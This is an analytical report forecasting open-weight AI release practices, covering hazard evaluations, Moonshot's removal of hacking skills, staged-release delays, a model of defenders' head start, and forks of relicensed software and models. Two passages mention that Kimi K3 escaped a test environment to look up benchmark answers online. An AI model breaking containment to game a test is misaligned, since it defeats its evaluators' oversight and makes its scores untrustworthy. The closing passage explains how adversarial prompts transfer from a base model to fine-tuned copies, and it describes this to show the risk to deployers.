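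Monitoring is even harder to publish. A host catches some abuse by noticing patterns in its traffic, such as one account sending hundreds of slightly different requests about the same piece of malware, but a developer can't see traffic on other people's computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of visibility as a risk of open release. The framework comes from the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself and has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made have a similar problem, because a company can add them on its own servers but users can remove them from a model they run themselves.

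Developers therefore aren't quite "withholding" monitoring, since they couldn't hand it over even if they wanted to. But they can choose to sell compliance. Mozilla lists three assurances that closed models offer as a package: a SOC 2 security audit, compliance with American health privacy law, and a promise not to retain customers' data. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, just behind the 27% who named hardware costs. Customers with these concerns have a practical reason to pay for hosting, as we would expect from GitLab's rule.

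### Hazard evaluations

Developers often publish the results of hazard tests but keep the questions private. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives scores on five tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and compares the model with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. This is far more detail than the misuse prediction implies.

The questions are harder to obtain, though OpenAI adapted one biology test from a public dataset and took its hacking challenges from public competitions. Another biology test, on practical laboratory knowledge, has never been published. A third uses 350 virology questions that the nonprofit SecureBio keeps private. For a fourth, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, changed some steps and introduced mistakes for the model to find. The test has 156 questions on 52 procedures, and every model scored below 36.4%, the benchmark for a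 strong human expert.

OpenAI says it avoids public test questions because of contamination, not misuse. Questions posted online may enter the training data of later models, which could then score well using memorized answers. GitLab can promise to publish every test for an open feature because a software test works just as well after it is published. A hazard test loses much of its value once it is public, so developers would have reason to keep even harmless questions secret.

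A developer can share details with outside reviewers without publishing them. OpenAI showed SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang unpublished details of how it had trained the adversarial versions. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Outsiders therefore influenced the tests, although the public can't check the details.

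Published results can also disappear for ordinary reasons. OpenAI planned to stop reporting an older set of refusal tests and rely on a harder set, because its recent models score almost perfectly on the older one. A forecaster who notices a missing score should check whether a better test has replaced the old one.

Model cards may still omit safety scores even if developers improve them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a separate "Safety Card" and asks anyone who significantly modifies a model to repeat its safety evaluation. The template strongly recommends the evaluation but leaves numerical benchmarks optional, so a developer could fill in the card properly without giving outsiders a score to compare.

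### Counting the parts

The table counts what each developer published. For hazard tests it covers only OpenAI and Moonshot, whose testing this section describes in detail.

| Part | Released | Partly released | Withheld, or none known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 4: Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Ai2 | 2: Alibaba (smaller sizes), Moonshot (K2, but none listed for K2.5) | 1: OpenAI |
| Safety-tuning data | 1: Ai2 | 0 | 6: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
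| Safety classifiers | 1: Ai2 | 4: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba (a separate classifier, without the full system on their own services) | 2: DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Hazard test results | 1: OpenAI | 1: Moonshot (hacking only) | 0 |
| Hazard test questions | 0 | 1: OpenAI | 1: Moonshot |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The buyer prediction is most accurate for base weights and the paid services around a classifier, while the misuse prediction is most accurate for OpenAI's adversarial versions. Tuning data have the most consistent record in the table. Developers most likely withhold them because of competition, which neither prediction is based on.

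These counts give rough starting probabilities for the next open-weight release from one of the six commercial developers. Five of the six have published at least some base weights, so Laplace's rule gives a 6/8, or 75%, chance that the next release will include them for at least one size. Four have published a classifier, which gives a 5/8, or about 63%, chance that one will accompany the next model family. None has published its safety-tuning data, which gives a 1/8, or about 13%, chance that the next release will include it. I would lower the last figure, because all six have competitors who could use the data.

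When a developer's own history is clear, it is a better guide than the group's. OpenAI released no base weights with gpt-oss, so a 75% chance that its next open model will include them is much too high. Google's record with Gemma suggests a chance higher than 75%.

### Removing a capability before release

A developer can also withhold a capability by never training the model in it. An index that checks for missing files won't detect this. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards out of its pretraining data. It published no comparison with an unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the filter made. The model still did well on written questions about biological threats.

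Moonshot did publish such a comparison in October 2026, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. The company found that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more of this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

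Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the earlier K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

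The removal had a much smaller effect than the announcement might suggest. Without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points above K3, and the removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Some of that reduction may be luck. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks because of the removal, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

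The removal also came late in training. K3.1 Pro inherits K3's pretraining, so it keeps any hacking knowledge from that stage, and a skilled user could add the security exercises back. OpenAI instead filtered the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that such filtering resists later retraining far better than defences added afterwards, but it did not test Moonshot's method.

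Moonshot's reason fits the misuse prediction. It doesn't want open models to push the limits of hacking ability, and it says closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It adds that open models also benefit defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. Maier points out that outsiders can't verify the comparison with closed models because the test is internal.

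Political pressure may also have mattered. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) places the decision amid growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks. Removing some data was a small concession, since few of Moonshot's customers need to write exploits. Otherwise, Moonshot held back less than Alibaba, which had removed image input from the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max. TechNode describes the published K3.1 Pro as multimodal.

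The scores also fit the marginal-risk argument. The unreduced model would have scored above DeepSeek's open model on this test, and the released one scored below it. Moonshot could therefore say that a more capable hacking model was already free to download. Moonshot chose and ran the test, so this may be a convenient coincidence, but a forecaster should expect other developers to aim for a score just below the best available substitute.

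Moonshot did train the stronger version, at least for testing. Nothing suggests that it sells access to that version, but doing so would be the AI equivalent of a paid security tier. Both predictions would then agree, because Moonshot would be withholding a dangerous capability from the public model and selling it to security firms that find it useful.

Moonshot's principle also doesn't commit the company to keeping the capability out of its open models permanently. Under the principle, Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that are already public, and those keep improving. A future Kimi could therefore solve everything the unreduced version solved and still satisfy the rule.

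## Forecasting how long a staged release lasts

A developer that withholds a model's weights at launch may still publish them later. Software companies have done something similar for decades, selling the newest version and making it open source after a fixed wait of years, which protects their income. In 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba waited less than two weeks to publish weights, which is long enough to help a product launch but probably too short to improve safety.

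### Delayed opening in software

*Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) surveys the practice for the Open Source Initiative. It covers only planned openings, so a company that unexpectedly publishes its old code doesn't qualify. Sentry, an error-tracking software company that uses a delayed licence itself, paid for the survey, but the researchers state that it did not influence their conclusions.

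The survey lists sixteen well-known projects under the Business Source License (BSL), which converts to an open source licence after at most four years. Eight of the projects, including HashiCorp's Terraform, set the full four years, four set three years, and the database ArcticDB set two. DragonflyDB set five years, but the four-year limit still applies, and two others count in calendar years. Sentry itself used the BSL with a three-year delay until November 2023, when it wrote the Functional Source License, which forbids only competing services and converts to the MIT or Apache licence after two years.

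The delay nearly always protects the owner's income. An early example is Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. From about 1998, its author, L. Peter Deutsch, published each new version under a licence that barred commercial redistribution, then released it under the GPL, a copyleft licence, when it was about a year old. Deutsch objected to companies that shipped Ghostscript with their fax software and paid nothing. Ghostscript's owners dropped the delay in 2006 because their customers were paying to avoid the GPL's sharing conditions and would have done so however new the free version was.

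Schoen and colleagues infer that a delay works best for fast-moving software, where customers will pay for the latest features. If a year-old version is good enough, few people will pay to avoid the wait. AI models become outdated much faster than databases, so by this reasoning even a short delay could be worth something to an AI developer.

Owners can do little to break the promise for code they have already published, because the licence sets the date and the change is automatic. Going by the survey's dates, the first BSL versions of most of the sixteen projects should already be open source. Terraform's first BSL version is due to become open source in August 2027.

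An owner can still stop making the promise for later versions, as Cockroach Labs did in 2024 when it replaced the BSL with its own enterprise licence. Promises made outside the licence are weaker, and Redis broke one about its core database. Schoen and colleagues also found that some projects that promised to open their code once they had funding or a nonprofit home never did.

### How long AI developers have waited

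AI developers have generally used the weaker kind of promise, a date in an announcement. The table shows the time between announcing a model and publishing its full weights. The figures for GPT-2, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 come from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

| Model | Announced | Wait for full weights | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 264 days | Smaller versions public, larger ones for selected partners |
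| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | None | |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | None | |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | None | |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 11 days | Paid service open to the public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 3 August 2026 | 9 or 10 days | Paid service open to the public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | 13 days at most | Paid service open to the public |

The uncertainty over Qwen3.8-Max's release date probably comes from time zones, since Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) dates the release to 13 August in China. Alibaba (2026) had promised the weights for "next week" and kept to that. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot promised K3's weights by 27 July and published them that day. Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November,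 and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were out.

The two companies therefore kept all three of their dated promises, or missed one by a day at most. Laplace's rule gives a (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%, chance that they will keep the next one. All three waits were shorter than two weeks, so the rule also gives an 80% chance that the next wait will be that short if the developer promises weights at launch.

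Vaguer promises have a worse record. In April 2025 Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, while still training it, and never published the weights. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI would open its Grok 2 model once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. The weights came out in August, a year after Grok 2's launch. Schoen and colleagues use the term event-driven relicensing for opening the previous version when a new proprietary one is released. They found this practice in early free software but thought it was much less common now, with owners favouring fixed dates.

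OpenAI's gpt-oss was also late, although the table lists no wait for it. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model in the coming months, then postponed it twice. The second time, in July, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. The weights came out on 5 August, 127 days after the first announcement. Commey counts from the day a developer presents a finished model, which is reasonable but leaves out any earlier wait.

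### Waiting for safety and waiting for sales

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 in 2019 because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released four sizes, in February, May, August and November, and let selected outside partners study the larger ones before the public had them. OpenAI had no paid service at the time, so it wasn't protecting sales, though it may have benefited from the publicity.

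The wait for Kimi K3 looks different. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said it was working out technical details with hosting companies and open source maintainers so that the model would run reliably everywhere. This is plausible because K3 uses a new design that existing software for running models didn't fully support, and Moonshot contributed code for it to vLLM, a popular program for this. But Moonshot sold access from the first day, at $15 per million output tokens, and gave no safety reason for the wait.

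Moonshot probably earned less from the 11-day wait before releasing K3's weights than it might seem. Three days after launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. A company that can't serve more customers gains little from keeping other hosts out for another week. The wait may have been more useful for signing the agreements that K3's licence requires of larger hosts, and seven hosts were ready when the weights came out. The wait covered about a ninth of K3's 99 days as Moonshot's flagship, though launch weeks are often the busiest.

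Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data for safety, but it finished this before the launch and published the test scores that day. The material in Constantin's report includes no safety reason for the 12-day wait that followed. Maier also pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were public.

How a wait before release ends is good evidence of its purpose. Nobody can recall published weights, so a wait gives the developer a last chance to cancel, but that matters only if the developer is willing to cancel. Moonshot set K3's release date in advance, and the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown with 230 people waiting, so cancelling would have been embarrassing. K3's escape from a test environment might have given the company a reason to pause, but it drew scrutiny only in August, after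 the weights were out.

A developer that releases a model without a wait may still have checked it carefully. OpenAI trained hostile versions of gpt-oss and had outside reviewers examine the tests before it announced the model. The time between finishing a model and launching it would be a better indicator of how carefully the developer checked it, but companies rarely disclose that.

### Commey's model of a head start for defenders

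Delaying a release can improve safety even if the developer learns nothing new, because defenders of computer systems can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get access to it. Vulnerability disclosure in software has long used the same idea. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes it only after the vendor has had time to write a fix. Commey cites this as the closest precedent. It is a better guide to safety delays than time-limited licences, which are about income.

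In Commey's model, selected defenders receive an AI model first, and the public release follows after a fixed window. Some well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, won't wait for the release. They may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs, or use a comparable model from elsewhere. The defenders get a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before these attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

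Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window, all measured in years. A rate of 4 a year means that defenders take three months on average. The chance of a head start is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

This is the paper's Proposition 5 in simpler notation. For any moment x during the window, the chance that defenders finish around then is proportional to m × e^(−mx), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−sx). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the window gives the formula. Its first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline, and its second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

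Commey's baseline for s is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. If m is 4, the first part is 4/4.95, or 0.808. For Kimi K3's 11 days (0.030 years), the second part is 1 − e^(−0.149), or 0.139, so the chance of a head start is about 11%. For GPT-2's 264 days (0.723 years), the second part rises to 0.972 and the chance to about 79%.

Setting m = 4 favors defenders, because it is the top of the range in Commey's main tests and the paper's baseline is 2.5. The table compares these two values and adds a 90-day window, a common deadline in vulnerability disclosure.

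| Window | Chance if m = 4 | Chance if m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 11% | 7% |
| 90 days | 57% | 42% |
| 264 days (GPT-2) | 79% | 66% |
| No public release | 81% | 72% |

The window would need to last about 71 days for an even chance if m is 4, and about 124 days if m is 2.5. Extending a window beyond GPT-2's length adds little, because one side has usually finished by then.

For very short windows, the chance that defenders finish in time is roughly m × t, so it depends almost entirely on how quickly they work. To have an even chance in an 11-day window, they would need to finish in about 16 days on average. That pace is conceivable for a single company that scans its own code with AI and ships fixes every month, as Discourse does, but customers who run the software themselves also have to install the fixes.

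#### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that both sides work at constant rates and independently of each other, so it doesn't cover a leak that helps both at once. It also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or not, that the developer keeps to the announced window, and that the selected defenders don't leak the model. It uses one typical deployment to represent all of them, although a large bank may finish in a week while a small hospital never starts. Commey also ignores defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitute during the window, which makes the window look slightly less useful than it is.

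The rates are illustrations, and Commey says nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders really need. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers needed that long to get a substitute for a new closed model, s would be about 2.2. With m at 4, GPT-2's window would then give a 64% chance, while K3's would still give 11%. Commey warns against equating the lag of open-weight models with the time attackers need, because an attacker may lack the hardware or skills to use a downloadable model.

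A larger problem is that none of the 2026 releases gave defenders the model first. Anyone, including attackers, could pay to use Kimi K3 from the first day, subject only to whatever safeguards and monitoring Moonshot had, so the 11% is probably too high. GPT-2 is a better fit because OpenAI gave selected partners early access to the larger versions. But in August 2019 two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest model 75 days before OpenAI released the original, so the last part of OpenAI's wait protected very little.

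#### Who else the wait affects

The formula also leaves out less capable attackers, who won't steal weights or train a rival model. Delaying the downloadable version keeps it from them for the whole wait, so an 11-day wait still has 11 days of value even if skilled attackers already have a substitute.

Withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years to find a substitute, while sophisticated attackers need about 1.05. This difference matters more the longer a developer restricts the model, unless enough defenders have early access. Commey's full model weighs such harms against the benefits of release. With the baseline values, the best policy is a defenders-first window of 1.72 years, but it only narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as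 a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of them, immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6%, a defenders-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities, but they show that a long wait can be the wrong choice even when it gives defenders a good head start.

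### Which waits serve safety

Of the waits in the table, only GPT-2's was long enough to serve safety, and OpenAI's conduct during it matches the reason it gave. The waits for Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly served the product launch. That included engineering work that helped the hosts as well as sales, so it would be unfair to call these waits purely a way of making money. A wait of two or three months would be borderline, and whether it served safety would depend on how fast defenders worked.

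A developer that wants a safety delay to work should tie it to results. Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise install them. Forecasters should expect a wait of months, and a real chance that the date will slip, if the developer announces which defenders get early access, makes the release depend on their progress, and doesn't sell the model more widely. If it opens a paid service and gives a date within a fortnight, the weights will probably arrive on time.

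## Forecasting forks

When a company closes a product that people rely on, users can accept the new terms, switch to something else, or continue developing the last open version themselves. Users continued about three in ten relicensed software projects, usually because companies had built their own products on the code. An AI model is much harder to continue developing and easier to switch away from, so a forecaster should expect outsiders to make many small modifications to a developer's last open model but almost never build a true successor.

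### How often relicensing leads to a fork

Dawn Foster, whose work supplied the count of about 18 relicensed projects, found five forks that developers had continued to maintain. Amazon forked Elasticsearch as OpenSearch and Kibana, Elastic's tool for displaying search data, as OpenSearch Dashboards. Several companies continued Terraform as OpenTofu. OpenBao is a fork of Vault, HashiCorp's store for passwords and keys, and people who had worked on Redis forked it as Valkey.

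Five out of 18 is 28%. Foster counts projects in both numbers, so Elasticsearch and Kibana count as two forks even though Elastic relicensed them together. Dividing the three vendors by the 18 projects would give 17%, which is too low because it mixes vendors with projects.

With only 18 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 51% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That range is too narrow because the method assumes the projects' outcomes are independent. HashiCorp relicensed Terraform and Vault in a single decision. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking it to reconsider, and if it had agreed, OpenTofu and OpenBao probably would not have been counted as forks. If the 18 projects came from 12 vendor decisions, three of which led to forks, the rate would be 25%, with an interval from 9% to 53%.

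The count may also be a little low. Lightbend moved Akka, a toolkit for programs that do many things at once, to the BSL in 2022, and other developers continued it as Pekko. Pekko became a top-level Apache project in May 2024 (Apache Software Foundation, 2024), but it isn't among Foster's five. Adding it would give six out of 18, or 33%. Foster's five also leave out Jellyfin, which volunteers created after the owner of the Emby media server closed its code in 2018. A starting probability of 30% is close enough, given how wide the interval is.

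### Three forks compared

Foster used commit records to work out who employed the regular contributors to three of the original projects and their forks. A regular contributor made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the others.

| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of relicensing | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
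| Days until the fork | 68 | 26 | 8 |
| Owner's share of commits, year before | 92% | 82% | 28% |
| Owner's share of commits afterwards | 91% | 91% | 74% (six months) |
| Regular outside contributors, before and after | 3, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 12, then 0 |
| Fork's regular contributors at first | 9 (first year) | 31 (first year) | 29 (first six months) |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no contributors when they changed their licenses, because almost no one outside the companies had been contributing. Each company's regular contributors wrote at least 90% of the lines of code added both before and after the change. Amazon had to find nearly all of OpenSearch's contributors anew. Only nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change later worked on the fork, and five of them were Amazon employees. None of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors had ever worked on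 Terraform. Employees of Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, made more than half of the changes to OpenTofu.

Redis is the opposite case. Its 12 regular outside contributors, from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, had made 54% of the commits in the year before the license change. Within six months none of them was contributing regularly. Of the first 29 regular contributors to the fork, Valkey, 18 had worked on Redis. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, counts 52 regular contributors at 13 companies in Valkey's first full year. Of these, 22 had worked on Redis, so the number of newcomers had grown from 11 to 30.

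The order of the three delays makes sense, since Valkey's developers already knew the code and could start within eight days, while Amazon needed ten weeks. The figures depend on which dates are used. Foster's earlier paper dates the OpenTofu fork to 25 August, which would make the delay 15 days instead of 26. Amazon had announced its plan in January 2021, before Elastic's new licence took effect.

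All three forks appeared within ten weeks. By Laplace's rule, the chance that a fork will appear that early, if it appears at all, is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. If the initial probability of a fork is 30%, then after ten weeks without one it falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%.

Foster also found that people keep using both the original and the fork, and that the relicensed project loses some users. The loss was larger for Terraform and Redis, whose forks began at a neutral foundation, than for Elasticsearch, whose fork belonged to Amazon until 2024. This evidence is indirect because it comes from GitHub stars and copies. Developers can star a project without running it, and large companies run much software that none of their staff has starred.

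### Why most contributors stay

*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) found no exodus of outside developers after licence changes at MongoDB, Kibana, Terraform and Confluent's Schema Registry, which keeps track of data formats. Redis, by contrast, might suggest that relicensing drives them away. The study compared the year before each change with the year after, sorted contributors into core, regular and occasional, and separated the vendor's employees from outsiders.

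Overall activity was mostly stable or slightly lower. The vendors' employees made most of the commits in both years. Some core contributors became less active, while some inactive ones returned. The researchers suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth without causing most contributors to leave.

The two studies' findings are consistent once the number of outside developers at the start is taken into account. Redis was the only project in Foster's comparison that started with a large group of outside developers to lose, and Lumbard and colleagues did not study it. They did study Kibana and Terraform, and both got lasting forks anyway. A fork therefore doesn't need to take developers from the original, because companies that only used the software can hire or assign their own.

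Licence changes of other kinds have no uniform effect on activity either. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) covers more than 131 million projects, including those that switched between restrictive (mostly copyleft) and permissive licences. After a move to permissive terms, activity rose in Python projects and fell in C projects. Few of these projects belong to vendors with investors, so the result doesn't transfer directly to relicensing by such vendors, but it is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how contributors react.

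### What predicts a fork

In all three of Foster's case studies, companies that earned money from the project paid for the fork. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service, Spacelift and its competitors sold services built around Terraform, and the cloud companies behind Valkey sold hosted Redis. Foster and Germonprez describe cloud providers as either starting the forks or joining them. Outside contributors seem to affect how quickly a fork starts more than whether it happens.

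Foster chose cases that ended in forks. Other relicensed projects may never have been forked even though companies depended on them, and the case studies can't show how many.

MongoDB is the best-known relicensing without a fork. Many Amazon customers wanted MongoDB, but Amazon offered them DocumentDB, its own database that works with programs written for MongoDB. Amazon would have had little use for a copy of the last free version, because the AGPL would have required it to publish any changes it made. The old Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis licences had no comparable condition for hosted services. Few people outside MongoDB also knew the code well enough to take it over. Any of these reasons might have been enough to prevent a fork, but one case can't show which of them mattered.

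Developers also fork software when its owner keeps the licence but restricts something else. In January 2025, two to three months after Perforce said it would publish Puppet's code less often, other developers forked the last Apache-licensed release as OpenVox. Consultants had built their services on the free version of Puppet, so they had the same motive as Spacelift. Foster and Germonprez name no fork of Linkerd or of Bitnami's images. The source code for both stayed public, so dissatisfied users could build the software without taking over its development.

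Forks may also be getting easier to maintain. MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data, lost its administration console and its ready-to-run builds before its owner archived the public code in February 2026. According to daily.dev's *MinIO Is Dead, Long Live MinIO*, one developer forked it, restored both, and included the result in a database package. The developer argues that AI coding tools make it feasible for one person to maintain a finished program. That is plausible if the program needs only fixes, though the fork is too young to count as sustained. The AGPL, MinIO's last free licence, evidently doesn't deter a developer who is happy to publish the changes.

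For the next relicensing, a forecaster could raise the 30% to about 50% if a company sells a product built on the project and the last open licence lets it keep doing so. Without such a company, 10% seems reasonable. Both adjustments are guesses, but the cases support their direction.

### What a fork of a model would be

When Meta launched a closed flagship model in April 2026, companies that had built on Llama could respond in three ways, none of which is quite a fork in the software sense.

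Users could keep running the old weights or pay another company to host them, but the old model wouldn't improve. It would be like running the last free version of Redis and never installing another update.

A company that hosts old weights can still restrain the developer's prices. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase for an open model, according to Mozilla. Customers who disliked the new price could look for another company running the same weights.

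Users could also train the old weights further. This is the closest thing to a fork that most people can afford, but the resulting model seldom competes with the developer's next flagship.

Finally, someone could pretrain a replacement, but almost no one except another AI developer could afford to, and such a developer would prefer to promote its own model. Gokaslan and Cohen's 2019 replication of GPT-2 came close, but GPT-2 was tiny by current standards. Amazon's DocumentDB is a better comparison than Valkey because Amazon wrote and controlled the substitute itself.

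### Derivative families

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model name the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One family began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and grew to 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantizations, copies that store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

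Most of IBM's direct derivatives were thus smaller copies of the same model. A quantization is closer to Bitnami's ready-made images than to Valkey, because it makes the product easier to run and nobody develops it separately afterwards.

Use is also concentrated among original models and their direct derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two steps removed from their original. If outsiders regularly took over a model and developed it through several versions, that share would probably be much larger. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and a company may download a model once and use it for years.

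The ten largest model families that Laufer and colleagues studied grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. New derivatives will therefore probably keep appearing for a while after a developer closes its line. They will probably become rarer as better models appear, but that would have happened even if the line had stayed open. The number of derivatives, such as the 300,000 that Alibaba reports for Qwen, measures how popular a family was, but not whether anybody could carry it on without Alibaba.

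### Moving to another developer's model

When a developer closes a model line, companies that use it can usually switch to another. The best public record of this switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Mozilla reports that Google's models received the most weekly requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek's overtook them on 3 August 2026. Since September 2025, DeepSeek's requests had grown 12.6 times and Google's three times. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

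At most one of the eight open models could therefore have been a Llama model, four months after Meta launched its closed flagship. This is weak evidence that closing drove users away, because Chinese models had been gaining ground before April and the figures don't track individual customers. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch models, since the service exists to make switching easy. The data also leave out users who run models on their own machines, as a hospital might.

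Mozilla's survey suggests that many other developers could switch without much trouble. Half of the respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. A company that already works with two suppliers has less reason to preserve an abandoned model than Spacelift had to preserve Terraform.

The table gives rough forecasts for the year after a developer closes a widely used line of open models. They are judgements because there have been only a few closings, all recent.

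| Response | Nearest software case | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Another company still sells access to the last open weights | Running the last free version | 95% |
| Somebody publishes a new derivative of those weights | Repackaging or adapting the last free version | 99% |
| Outsiders pretrain a successor and present it as a continuation of the line | Valkey | Under 5% |

A forecaster should not apply the software rate of 30% to the last row, because a few dozen engineers can take over a program but not a model.

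### Licences, documentation and safety down the chain

People who build derivative models often change the licence. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the Gemma agreement, but the licences that most commonly replaced it were Apache and MIT, which do not require this.

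The 15% probably understates the rate for restricted models. More than 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive, and a person who adapts an Apache-licensed model has little reason to change the terms. Some of the changes may be careless, since the licence is a label that the uploader chooses.

Restrictions disappear more often when a model is built into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. The researchers' own tool could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, which suggests that many developers don't check the licences.

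Mislabelling a derivative doesn't give its users any permission that the original developer withheld, at least if the original terms are enforceable. But those users may never learn of the terms. Moonshot will therefore find it easier to collect its hosting fee from companies that take Kimi K3 directly from Moonshot than from a small host that finds an adapted copy labelled as MIT-licensed. Clauses that forbid harmful uses will likewise be harder to enforce against users of mislabelled copies.

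Derivatives also come with less safety information. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is, on average, about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain wording such as "automatically generated". A short card can be enough, since a quantization may need only a link to its parent. But a fine-tuned model can behave quite differently from its parent, and filling in a template automatically doesn't test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

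A fork's refusals may well be weaker than its parent's, because fine-tuning can damage safety tuning even when nobody intends it. But the parent's flaws tend to survive. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models. Suppose an insurer adapts an open model to answer customers' questions and keeps the adapted version private. An attacker who guesses which model the insurer started from can download it, develop an attack on it at leisure and then try the same attack on the insurer's chatbot.

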